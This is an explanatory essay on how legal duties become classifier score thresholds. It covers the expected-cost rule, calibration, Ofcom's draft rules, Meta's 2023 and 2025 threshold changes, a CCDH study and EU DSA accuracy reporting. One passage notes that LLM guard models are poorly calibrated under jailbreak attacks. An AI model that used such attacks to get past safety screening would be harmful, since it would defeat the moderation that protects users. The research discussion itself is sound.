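# How legal and ethical duties are turned into classifier thresholds

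## From a legal duty to a number and an action

A classifier is a program that scores each item by how likely it is to belong to a category, such as hate speech, a person's name in a medical record, or a loan that the borrower will fail to repay. The threshold (also called the cutoff) is the score at which the system acts. The action is what the system then does, such as blocking, removing or hiding a post, masking a name, refusing an application, or sending the item to a person who decides.

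Platforms, hospitals, lenders and police forces use classifiers to meet duties that legislators and regulators expressed in words. A platform must take down illegal content swiftly, a hospital that releases patient data must keep the risk of re-identification very small, and a lender must not discriminate. These duties don't specify the classifier score at which to act, so someone has to choose it. That person may be an official with a public mandate or an engineer tuning the system in the week before release.

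### One classifier at two thresholds

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 new posts to check, of which 10,000 are unlawful. The base rate, the share of all items that truly belong to the category, is therefore 1%. A classifier scores every post between 0 and 1, and the platform removes every post that scores above a threshold. Its engineers try two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
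|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts removed | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Lawful posts removed (false positives) | 250 | 4,000 |
| Unlawful posts left up (false negatives) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 67% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |

A false positive is an item that the system acted on but should have left alone, which in this example is a lawful post that the platform took down. A false negative, or miss, is an item that the system should have acted on but didn't. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, which is 5,000 out of 5,250 at the high threshold and 8,000 out of 12,000 at the low one. Recall is the share of the 10,000 unlawful posts that the platform removed.

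With the same classifier, lowering the threshold catches another 3,000 unlawful posts but also takes down another 3,750 lawful ones. A better classifier would take down fewer lawful posts for each unlawful one it caught, but unless it made no errors, the platform would still have to choose between missing more unlawful posts and taking down more lawful ones.

A duty to moderate "accurately" gives no basis for choosing between the two thresholds either. Overall accuracy, the share of posts the system handles correctly, is 99.5% at the high threshold and 99.4% at the low one. A program that never removed anything would be 99.0% accurate, because 99 posts in 100 are lawful.

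Precision also depends on the base rate, which the engineers do not control. Suppose the platform's owner moves the same classifier to a service where only 1,000 posts in a million are unlawful, keeps the low threshold, and finds that it still wrongly removes about 0.4% of lawful posts. The classifier now removes 800 unlawful posts and about 4,000 lawful ones, so precision drops from 67% to about 17%. The 0.4% is the false positive rate, which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines in its draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) as false positives divided by all the items that are actually negative. A classifier can therefore have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of what it removes.

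In *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026), Ofcom accepted that tools for detecting terrorism and child sexual abuse material would run mainly on benign data. The National Crime Agency had asked for test sets with an explicit ratio of benign to illegal content, but Ofcom's advice sets no fixed ratio. A precision figure from one developer's test set may therefore not hold on a live service or be fairly comparable with another developer's figure.

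### The cost rule

There is a standard way to choose a threshold if someone can say how bad each kind of error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. For a yes-or-no action, the threshold follows from this principle in three lines of algebra.

The rule needs calibrated scores, that is, scores that match real frequencies, so that of all posts scored 0.8 about 80% are unlawful. Call a post's calibrated score p. Call the cost of a wrongful removal C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper option when

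p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If a false negative is instead four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.2. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad. Many programs use 0.5 by default.

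The rule can also be applied in reverse. Anyone who acts on calibrated scores at a threshold t behaves as though a wrongful action were t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss, even if they never considered the ratio. At 0.95 the ratio is 19 to 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports two American thresholds for prescribing drugs to prevent breast cancer. An older standard recommends treatment above a 1.66% risk of cancer, and a newer one, from the US Preventive Services Task Force, sets the threshold at 3%. By the same rule, the older threshold implies that an untreated cancer case is about 59 times as bad as a needless treatment, and the newer one implies about 32 times. Two panels could agree entirely about the biology and still choose different thresholds, which is why some philosophers hold that setting a threshold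 is a value judgment.

In the invented example, 6,750 posts lie between the two thresholds, and 3,000 of them (44%) are unlawful. If the platform can choose only between these two thresholds, the low one is better when a miss is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful removal (3,750 lawful posts divided by 3,000 unlawful ones). Otherwise, the high one is better.

Thresholds are easy to confuse with precision. If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 means the least certain post the platform removes is 80% likely to be unlawful. Most removed posts score higher, so precision over all removals will exceed 80%, by an amount that depends on how the scores are spread. A company that announces "90% confidence" could mean either the threshold or the precision.

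### Poor calibration and unequal harms

The formula gives the wrong answer when the scores are not probabilities, which is often the case. Many classifiers produce scores that rank items sensibly but mean little in themselves. *To do or not to do* (2021), on cost-sensitive decisions, warns that such scores are not enough for the cost-based threshold. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes the practical problem in content moderation, where a vendor may sell separate scores for categories such as weapons, blood and rude gestures. A cutoff of 0.42 may be high enough for one category and far too low for another.

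More recent systems have the same weakness. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that screen another AI system's inputs and outputs, on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was markedly poor under jailbreak attacks, which are inputs designed to get around safety rules. Overconfidence changes how a threshold weighs wrongful removals against unlawful posts left up. Suppose a platform picks a threshold of 0.95 because it considers a wrongful removal 19 times as bad as leaving an unlawful post up. If only 80% of the posts that score 0.95 are in fact unlawful, the platform is in effect treating a wrongful removal as only 4 times as bad.

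When a model is badly calibrated, engineers can rescale its scores. Alternatively, they can ignore the formula, try many thresholds on labelled examples held back from training, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that picking the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. Both methods require labelled examples that resemble the live material, and someone must still state the costs.

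*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that even good calibration holds only on average and does not control the probability for any individual item. Suppose half the posts scoring 0.8 come from speakers of one dialect and half from speakers of another, and that 95% of the first group's posts at that score are unlawful, compared with 65% of the second group's. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but with a threshold just below 0.8, the second group has seven times as many posts wrongly removed at that score as the first.

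The harm from an error also differs between people. Removing a holiday photograph may annoy one user but cost another, who lives on advertising revenue, a week's income. In principle every record can have its own threshold, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* handles varying costs this way. In practice, clinical guidelines and other applications commonly use one conventional threshold for everybody, as *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) notes. The paper studies a planner who combines such a threshold with a prediction model of the wrong form, one that could not reproduce the true probabilities however much data it had. It measures the worst-case loss of welfare compared with a planner who knows the true probabilities. That loss shrinks to zero as data accumulate if the model and the person-specific thresholds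 are right, but it generally does not if the model is wrong. A threshold that would be optimal for the right model may also be a poor choice for the wrong one. But if the planner can safely assume that risk never falls as the measured characteristic rises, well-chosen thresholds often bring the loss close to zero.

Organisations also depart from the cost rule because they have limited staff. If moderators can review 2,000 posts a day, the system sends them the 2,000 highest-scoring posts, and the threshold is the score of the 2,000th post.

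### How researchers come to assume a threshold

People who build and test classifiers usually don't state how bad they consider each kind of error to be. Flores and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, a leading machine learning venue; FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability; and CHIL, which covers health. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, the most common measure at both. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it is the right measure only where a wrongful action and a miss are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that using it in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

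The most common measure in the health papers was AUC-ROC, which summarises how well the scores rank positives above negatives across all possible thresholds, so no threshold has to be named. When each decision stands alone, AUC-ROC in effect averages over different weightings of false positives against false negatives. The spread of the model's own scores sets how much each weighting contributes, so the model ends up determining how much each kind of error counts. Few papers used measures that average over a range of weightings specified by a person. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the papers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the gap is wide enough that a fair number of sorting mistakes would not close it. The survey covers research papers, and companies may test their products differently.

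Which model performs best can depend on the range of thresholds used to compare them. On a breast cancer dataset, a model that Flores and colleagues had tuned to a 2% threshold did worse than the other models over the full range of thresholds but better than all of them between 1.66% and 3%, the only range that clinicians were debating.

### Open-textured rules

The law seldom states how much worse one kind of error is than another, often on purpose. If it did, much of the work of setting a threshold would be arithmetic. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote about the open texture of law. He held that a legal concept has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", phrases that *Metis AI* (2026) quotes from him. Here, an open-textured rule is one whose words, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "very small", leave its application to later judgment.

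Legislators have good reasons to use terms like "fair" and "unconscionable". As *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, these terms give courts discretion, which lets judges avoid the unjust results that a strict rule would produce in a case nobody foresaw. The paper questions whether software can apply such terms by breaking them into well-defined factors, because no complete list of factors exists. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours turning law into executable code where possible, but acknowledges that words like "reasonable" and "material" are deliberately hard to encode. It lists data protection and financial regulation among the fields that are easier to encode.

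With a classifier, nobody has to define "abusive" exhaustively if annotators can label 50,000 examples and a program can learn the pattern. Annotators make part of the judgment that a court would have made case by case when they label the examples, and whoever sets the threshold makes the rest by choosing where to divide the borderline cases. If posts are removed at a score of 0.80, a post at 0.81 comes down and one at 0.79 stays up. Nobody considers the post further unless the system sends it to a human reviewer or the user can appeal.

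### The chain of choices

Eight choices, made by different people, usually separate the statute from the removed post. Each choice can add a number. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | A number that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Legislator; a regulator for codes and guidance | A maximum error rate written into the rule |
| Working definition | Lawyers and the policy team | Three unwanted messages count as harassment |
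| Labelled examples | Annotators, under the policy team's instructions | Two of three annotators must agree |
| Measure of error | Engineers | Recall counts double in the evaluation |
| Error target (a precision or recall level fixed before anyone sees the results) | Policy team with engineers; sometimes a regulator | Precision of at least 95% |
| Threshold | Engineers, or the customer where a vendor supplies the scores | 0.8 |
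| Action | Policy and product teams | Remove above 0.9, human review from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Appeal | The organisation's own reviewers, then a regulator or court | Re-examine the threshold if 10% of appeals succeed |

A number fixed early in the chain constrains the later ones without determining them. A 95% precision target, for instance, means that 95% of the items the system flags should be ones the annotators labelled as violations. If the annotators read the working definition too broadly, the system can meet that target while removing a lot of lawful speech. The threshold needed to meet the target also changes each time the engineers retrain the model.

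Son and colleagues show how the middle of the chain works commercially. The vendor supplies scores for narrow categories, and the customer, a social media platform, writes a decision rule that combines them. For example, a children's service might remove any image that shows a child together with either a weapon or physical violence. The customer then sets a precision target, perhaps the precision of its human moderators, and searches for the thresholds that catch the most prohibited content while meeting that target. Human moderators handle the rest. By putting precision ahead of recall, the customer implicitly weighs the harm of wrongful removals against the harm of missed content, without assigning a value to either.

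A British rule on intimate images shows how a legal duty leads to a threshold. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on platforms regarding illegal content, and criminal statutes define the offence of sharing intimate images. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) then recommend that certain services use hash matching to find such images. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Cryptographic hash matching finds only exact copies, while perceptual hash matching also finds near copies. Perceptual matching therefore requires someone to decide how close a copy must be to count as a match, which is in effect a threshold. Under the draft, the provider should configure the matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall".

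Ofcom gives no figure for that balance but lists what the provider should take into account: the risk of harm on the service, including how common such images are there; the proportion of detected content that is a false positive; and how well the provider's systems identify false positives. The provider should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it decided on it. The measure applies to high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and to some others regardless of size. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to put measures against these images in place.

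The provider's action depends on the evidence. The first time an image matches an unverified hash, the provider should treat the match as grounds for suspicion and review the content. For other matches, it may take the image down at once if it has enough confidence in the technology. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) says that a provider that sets its matching threshold to favour recall will probably need more human review, but that less may be appropriate where the technology is dependable and delay would prolong the harm to the person in the picture. The guidance weighs that harm against the flagged user's loss of income and of access to the service, which correspond to the two costs in the cost rule.

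Under the guidance, providers should also examine content that the tool did not detect, using complaints, user reports and samples. Without that step, a provider cannot estimate recall. Providers tend to learn about false positives because users whose lawful posts are removed have a reason to appeal. A provider learns about a miss only if a victim or another user reports it, or if the provider looks for it.

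Numbers in an official document may measure something other than error. Ofcom can in some circumstances require a service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual abuse content, and accreditation depends on minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's May 2026 draft of these standards set pass marks of 80 out of 100 for performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, and 60 for each broad principle and overall. An assessor awards the marks for the developer's evidence, giving each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 otherwise. The developer must evaluate its tool against the false positive rate and show that the tool can detect the content in question, but the draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum precision or recall. The Secretary of State published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy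 in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

Ofcom calls the standards in its advice "deliberately principles-based", and argues that they must fit both kinds of content, although terrorism material in particular can need nuanced judgments about context. Critics of its wider plans for automated detection find the approach too loose. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a commentary from a British society for technology lawyers, objects that a tool with access only to a post and some platform data will lack facts that can separate guilt from innocence, and that it does not take many false positives to make an interference with free expression disproportionate. Detection will soon extend beyond copies of known images. Ofcom concluded its consultation *Online Safety* (2025) with a statement on 16 November 2026, in which it decided to recommend technology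 that detects previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, and it plans to consult next spring on detecting a broader range of harms. A single error rate for all of these would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others, so Ofcom's reluctance to set one is understandable. But this leaves the provider to decide how many wrongful removals to accept in order to miss less illegal content. Under the intimate-image measure, the provider should record that decision in writing but is not asked to publish it.

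## Meta's confidence thresholds for hostile comments, 2023 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered its thresholds for hostile content across part of the Middle East in October 2023. In January 2025 it announced that it would require more certainty before removing posts. Meta chose the numbers itself both times. "Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories", a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell, reported the 2023 figures on 21 October 2023. Meta gave no figures when it announced the 2025 change.

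### Three thresholds for hiding a comment

US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Wall Street Journal's figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 14 December 2023. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems rated it 80% certain to break the platform's rules. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta halved that threshold to 40% "over a swath of the Middle East". It soon lowered the threshold again, to 25%, for users in the Palestinian territories alone. Meta called such steps "temporary risk response measures", and according to the Journal it had used them before in wars and around the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

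Hiding a comment is milder than removing it. Biddle (2023) reported in *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram* that users found their comments at the bottom of the comments section, where readers had to click to see them. Many contained a Palestinian flag, and one consisted only of three flags. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was hiding comments with the emoji in certain "offensive" contexts. Nobody outside Meta knows how the three-flag comment scored, so they can't tell whether Instagram hid it because of the lower threshold, as it would with a score of 30%, or would have hidden it anyway, as with a score of 85%.

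The stated reason for the cuts was a surge in abuse. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, an Israeli summary of the Journal's article, reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, along with more violent content. Meta found the 40% threshold adequate in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments there broke the rules, so Meta had to lower the threshold further to match the results elsewhere.

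Meta's Dubai team and Muslim employees were angry about the 25% threshold and clashed with the Tel Aviv team over it. One employee wrote on an internal forum, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment."

Meta also treated the two main languages of the conflict differently. Biddle's article in The Intercept (2023) quoted the Journal's finding that Meta had not been running its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked the data to make the classifier work adequately. Without scores from that classifier, Meta had nothing to which it could apply a hostile-speech threshold. A month earlier, according to the Middle East Institute, Meta had told its Oversight Board that it had met its goal of having a working Hebrew classifier.

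### What the cuts implied

The cost rule applies only if the scores were calibrated. If they were, the usual 80% threshold means that a wrongful hide is four times as bad as a miss. At 40%, a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful hide, and at 25% it is three times as bad. The weight on a miss relative to a wrongful hide therefore grew twelvefold for Palestinian users within a few weeks.

A comment scoring between 25% and 40% stayed in view if it came from Lebanon but went to the bottom of the page if it came from the West Bank. If the scores were calibrated, roughly 60% to 75% of the comments in that band would have been harmless, so the difference would mostly have affected people in the West Bank who wrote harmless comments. The number of comments in the band is unknown.

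Meta's explanation doesn't fit the cost rule very well. A calibrated score already reflects how common hostile comments are in a region, so more comments pass 40% where hostility is more common, even if the threshold stays the same. The spokesperson's phrase about matching results suggests a different aim, which was to expose readers everywhere to about the same amount of abuse. Suppose two regions each produce 10,000 comments, of which 100 are hostile in the first and 300 in the second, and the filter catches half of the hostile ones. Readers see 50 hostile comments in the first region and 150 in the second. To get the second region down to 50, the filter has to catch 250 of the 300, which it can only do by acting on weaker evidence. Readers in the two regions then see equal amounts of hostility, but harmless comments in the second are more likely to be hidden.

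There are two other possible justifications. Meta may have thought that a missed comment from the Palestinian territories did more damage than one from Lebanon, though neither Warren nor Ynetnews, in their accounts of the Journal's article, attributes that argument to the company. Or the classifier may have scored Palestinian Arabic too low, in which case a score of 25% could have corresponded to a higher real probability. Ynetnews does report that the automated systems struggled with the Palestinian dialect, but earlier evidence suggests errors in the opposite direction. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta had commissioned to review its conduct during the fighting of May 2021, found that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. That finding makes it harder to assume that the system was too lenient towards Arabic speakers, but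 it concerns removals in an earlier conflict and doesn't show how well the comment classifier worked in 2023.

### The Oversight Board's two decisions

The Oversight Board is an independent organisation that reviews selected decisions by Meta to remove content or leave it up. Meta launched it in 2020, as PBS notes. In December 2023 the Board used its expedited procedure for the first time, and five-member panels decided two cases from the Israel-Hamas conflict in 12 days.

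The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned an Instagram video from the second week of November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed it under the company's policy on violent and graphic content, without human review. The user appealed, and the systems rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

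After the Board selected the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed visible internal organs, which the policy prohibited, and restored it behind a warning screen. The Board thought the lowered threshold may have made the error more likely. That is plausible but unproven, since a video that scored high at the appeal might also have been removed under the old threshold. Meta also accepted that the video should have stayed up even if organs were visible, because the user had posted it to raise awareness. The Board found that Meta's systems did not appear able to apply a warning screen based on that kind of context. If a classifier scores only how graphic a video is, changing the threshold will not make it take the user's purpose into account.

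The second case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, did not directly involve the thresholds. A Facebook user had posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life on 7 October. Meta had stored a copy of the footage in a bank of prohibited videos, and its systems removed matching posts. Families of the hostages then began sharing such footage to campaign for their release, and Meta made an exception for it. The exception applied from about 20 October to accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, and from 16 November to everyone. Meta announced it on 5 December. The Board approved the exception but found that Meta took too long to extend and announce it.

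The Board confirmed in both decisions that Meta had lowered its thresholds, but it published no percentages. The change covered four policies (violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment) and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. These thresholds were for removing content, while the Journal's figures were for hiding comments, so the 25% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to the Al-Shifa case. Meta described the change as temporary, but the thresholds were still below their earlier levels on 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

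The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but the Board cannot order the company to adopt a particular threshold. It can recommend changes to policy and enforcement, but Meta decides how far to follow them, and the Board recorded that Meta had only partly implemented one earlier recommendation. In these cases, Meta had restored both videos before the rulings. It told the press that it would therefore take no further action on them, and that there would be no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations. The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos* adds that Meta planned no concrete policy changes to its automated moderation.

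The Board repeated some earlier advice relevant to thresholds. It had asked Meta to tell users when automation acts on their content. Meta said it now did this worldwide, but the Board was still waiting for evidence. The Board had also asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed. Those figures would give outsiders at least a partial view of how many mistakes a lower threshold causes.

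### Human-rights tests for a threshold

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that restricts expression must meet the tests of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. Restrictions must also be non-discriminatory. The covenant binds states, and the Board uses these tests to interpret Meta's voluntary commitments. The Board applied them mainly to the two removals and to Meta's handling of the restored videos, but each test can also be applied to a threshold.

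Legality requires rules that are accessible and clear enough for people to know what they may say. Lowering a threshold makes this requirement harder to meet, because more comments disappear while the published rule stays the same. In October 2023, Meta announced that it had made it easier for users to delete comments in bulk and that Facebook had stopped showing the first one or two comments under posts in the feed (Fortune, 2023). Meta also publicly limited who could comment on posts from the region. In its reply to Warren on 29 January 2024, Meta acknowledged that it had lowered the confidence level at which it acts automatically. But it did not mention the lower Palestinian threshold, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024).

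Publishing the exact threshold would help users little, since they can't see their own comments' scores, and it might help people who test their wording to stay just below it. Meta could still announce that it has lowered a threshold, which policies and places the change covers, and when it will end. The Board had already asked for this kind of notice, with an expiry date, when Meta makes temporary exceptions that allow more speech, and the case for notice seems at least as strong when Meta temporarily allows less.

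Protecting people from threats and abuse is a legitimate aim, and the Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures. To meet the necessity test, Meta must use the least intrusive means that would work, so a 25% threshold is easier to defend for a comment that readers can still open than for a post that Meta deletes. When Meta removed posts by matching them to stored videos, it did not apply the usual penalties to users. The Board welcomed this but found it insufficient to protect people sharing evidence of possible abuses.

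Proportionality depends on how many harmless comments Meta hid for each hostile one, and the company has not released that figure. It told Warren that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it did not break the total down by language or region. Warren had asked for every regional threshold change in the previous five years, with its location, dates, language, reason and level, and the number of posts affected. The follow-up letter repeated the request and cited Human Rights Watch, which had documented more than 300 users who could not appeal against a restriction because the buttons were disabled or didn't work.

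The most difficult question for Meta is whether it discriminated by applying one threshold to Palestinian users and another to their neighbours. Meta defended this by pointing to equal results. That defence might hold if Meta could show that the two groups had comments wrongly hidden at similar rates, or that the danger was much greater in one place. In the Al-Shifa decision the Board recalled BSR's finding of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but it did not rule on the comment thresholds.

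### The reversal of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced two changes to Meta's filters, in a statement transcribed by Tech Policy Press. Meta would use the filters to look for illegal content and severe violations, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also tune the filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off in which Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Techdirt took this as an admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at scale.

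Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirmed that the company had raised thresholds, switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and in some cases begun requiring several layers of review before a removal. Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States.

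The number of mistakes can halve without the filter becoming more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same precision also makes half as many mistakes. Meta reported acting on less content in many policy areas, but nobody outside the company can work out whether precision improved without the number of US removals in both periods. Meta said it planned to add figures on its mistakes to its regular enforcement reports later that year.

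Meta measures misses by prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people see breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed roughly level for most types of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called this increase small, which it is in absolute terms, but it is a relative rise of roughly 30% to 50%. Meta attributed part of it to its work on reducing mistakes, the trade-off Zuckerberg had described.

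### The "Safety Off" study

The best-known outside attempt to measure the effect is *Safety Off: How threats and abuse surged following Meta's policy changes*, published on 9 June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. The study covered the six months before the policy change and the six months after. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy, according to manual checks.

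Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, which headlines reported as a fourfold increase, while the total number of comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. As a share of all comments, threats rose by about two-thirds. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) gives the totals for all abusive comments.

| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after | Change in rate |
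|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8.2 | 13.6 | 1.7 times |
| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 | none |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 | 1.3 times |

The number of death threats and their rate per comment both matter. A politician who receives four times as many death threats is worse off, however many other comments there are. The rate is more informative for judging Meta's filters, because the growth in comments would by itself account for nearly half of the growth in threats.

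The 79% may be the share of flagged comments that human checkers agreed with. In that case, about 6,000 of the 7,600 threats were real, and there would still be a rise from one period to the next as long as the models erred equally often in both. The figure can hardly be the accuracy over all comments, because a 21% error rate on the 5.6 million later comments would mean nearly 1.2 million errors, about 15 times the number of comments that the models labelled abusive.

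Meta questioned the conclusions but said it could not comment fully without reviewing the research in detail. It told the magazine WIRED that, according to its own data, the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, because a hundred politicians' pages are a tiny part of Facebook and abuse could rise there without changing the overall rate much. WIRED reported that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance and had not addressed them directly. Many of those comments reportedly disappeared from Facebook shortly before CCDH published its research.

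Even if every label were right, the study could not isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta made several other changes around the same time. It switched off some filters and waited for user reports before acting on lesser violations. Its automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two half-years, while user reports grew only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Meta also began recommending political content more actively, which probably brought in many of the extra comments and may have shown politicians' posts to more hostile readers. Press accounts differ on the cause of the rise. Security Management linked it to the cut in automated enforcement, whereas Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, linked it to the end of Meta's fact-checking programme.

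Politics also changed between the two periods, with a presidential election in the first and the opening months of a new administration in the second. The study had no comparison group of pages where Meta had left its filters unchanged. The rise may also have been exaggerated because researchers can collect only the public comments that are still online. If CCDH gathered both sets at the same time, Meta and its users had had six months longer to delete the earlier comments.

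The pattern in the table is also odd if thresholds were the main cause. Meta had said that it would keep its filters on severe violations and relax them for lesser ones. Yet threats of violence, which would presumably count as severe, became more common per comment, while bullying and harassment did not. Perhaps the filters for threats weakened more than Meta intended, or perhaps commenters' language had become more violent. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the classifier's scores for the comments on these pages and the thresholds before and after January 2025. She could then check how many of the comments that scored between the old and new thresholds were threats.

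## The EU's duty to report the accuracy of automated moderation

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, lets platforms choose their own thresholds, as Meta did in 2023 and 2025. But it requires most platforms that operate in the EU to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. It also gives users ways to contest individual decisions and requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year.

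### What the Act and its template require

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires providers to report any use of automated tools in content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give these indicators for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Both duties cover content that is illegal and content that only breaks the platform's own rules. Very large platforms report every six months, and most others once a year.

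The Act doesn't define accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides some of the missing detail in a template, which applies to moderation from 1 July 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1, with separate rows for each type of system, such as each classifier. Further rows cover moderation on the platform's own initiative, notices from users, notices from "trusted flaggers" (organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content) and each language. Platforms must also explain in free text how they calculated the figures.

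Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and former trust and safety data scientist, criticises the implementing act in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* because it "did not touch on metric definitions". The regulation's text supports him on that narrow point. It gives no formula for any of the three measures, and it doesn't say who decides whether a post broke the rules or how a platform should pick the posts to check. It does list some synonyms, such as "positive predictive value" for precision, so a statistician would know which standard formulas the Commission had in mind. But it also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", and nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone.

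Davy complains more broadly that the Act mostly demands counts of removals and appeals, with the accuracy indicators as the one exception. This understates what the template requires, since it also asks for a measure of prevalence. Davy himself lists prevalence, along with precision and recall, among the measures a useful report should contain.

In the template's free-text section, platforms must give a qualitative description of "the parameters set" for their automated tools. A threshold is a parameter, so this is the closest the template comes to requiring platforms to disclose one. But a platform can presumably write that it tunes its classifiers to avoid wrongful removals, without giving a number.

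### The case for precision and recall

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a 2023 preparatory draft of the template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". They argue that the law itself supports reading "accuracy" as precision and recall.

Wei and colleagues start from the vagueness of "accuracy" in the DSA. When one EU law leaves a term vague, lawyers may look at how another uses it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and a footnote in the expert guidelines that inspired the Act warns that accuracy is only one performance metric and may not suit every application. Wei and colleagues conclude that accuracy in the DSA should mean whichever measures fit the task, though a footnote in guidelines for a different law is fairly weak support.

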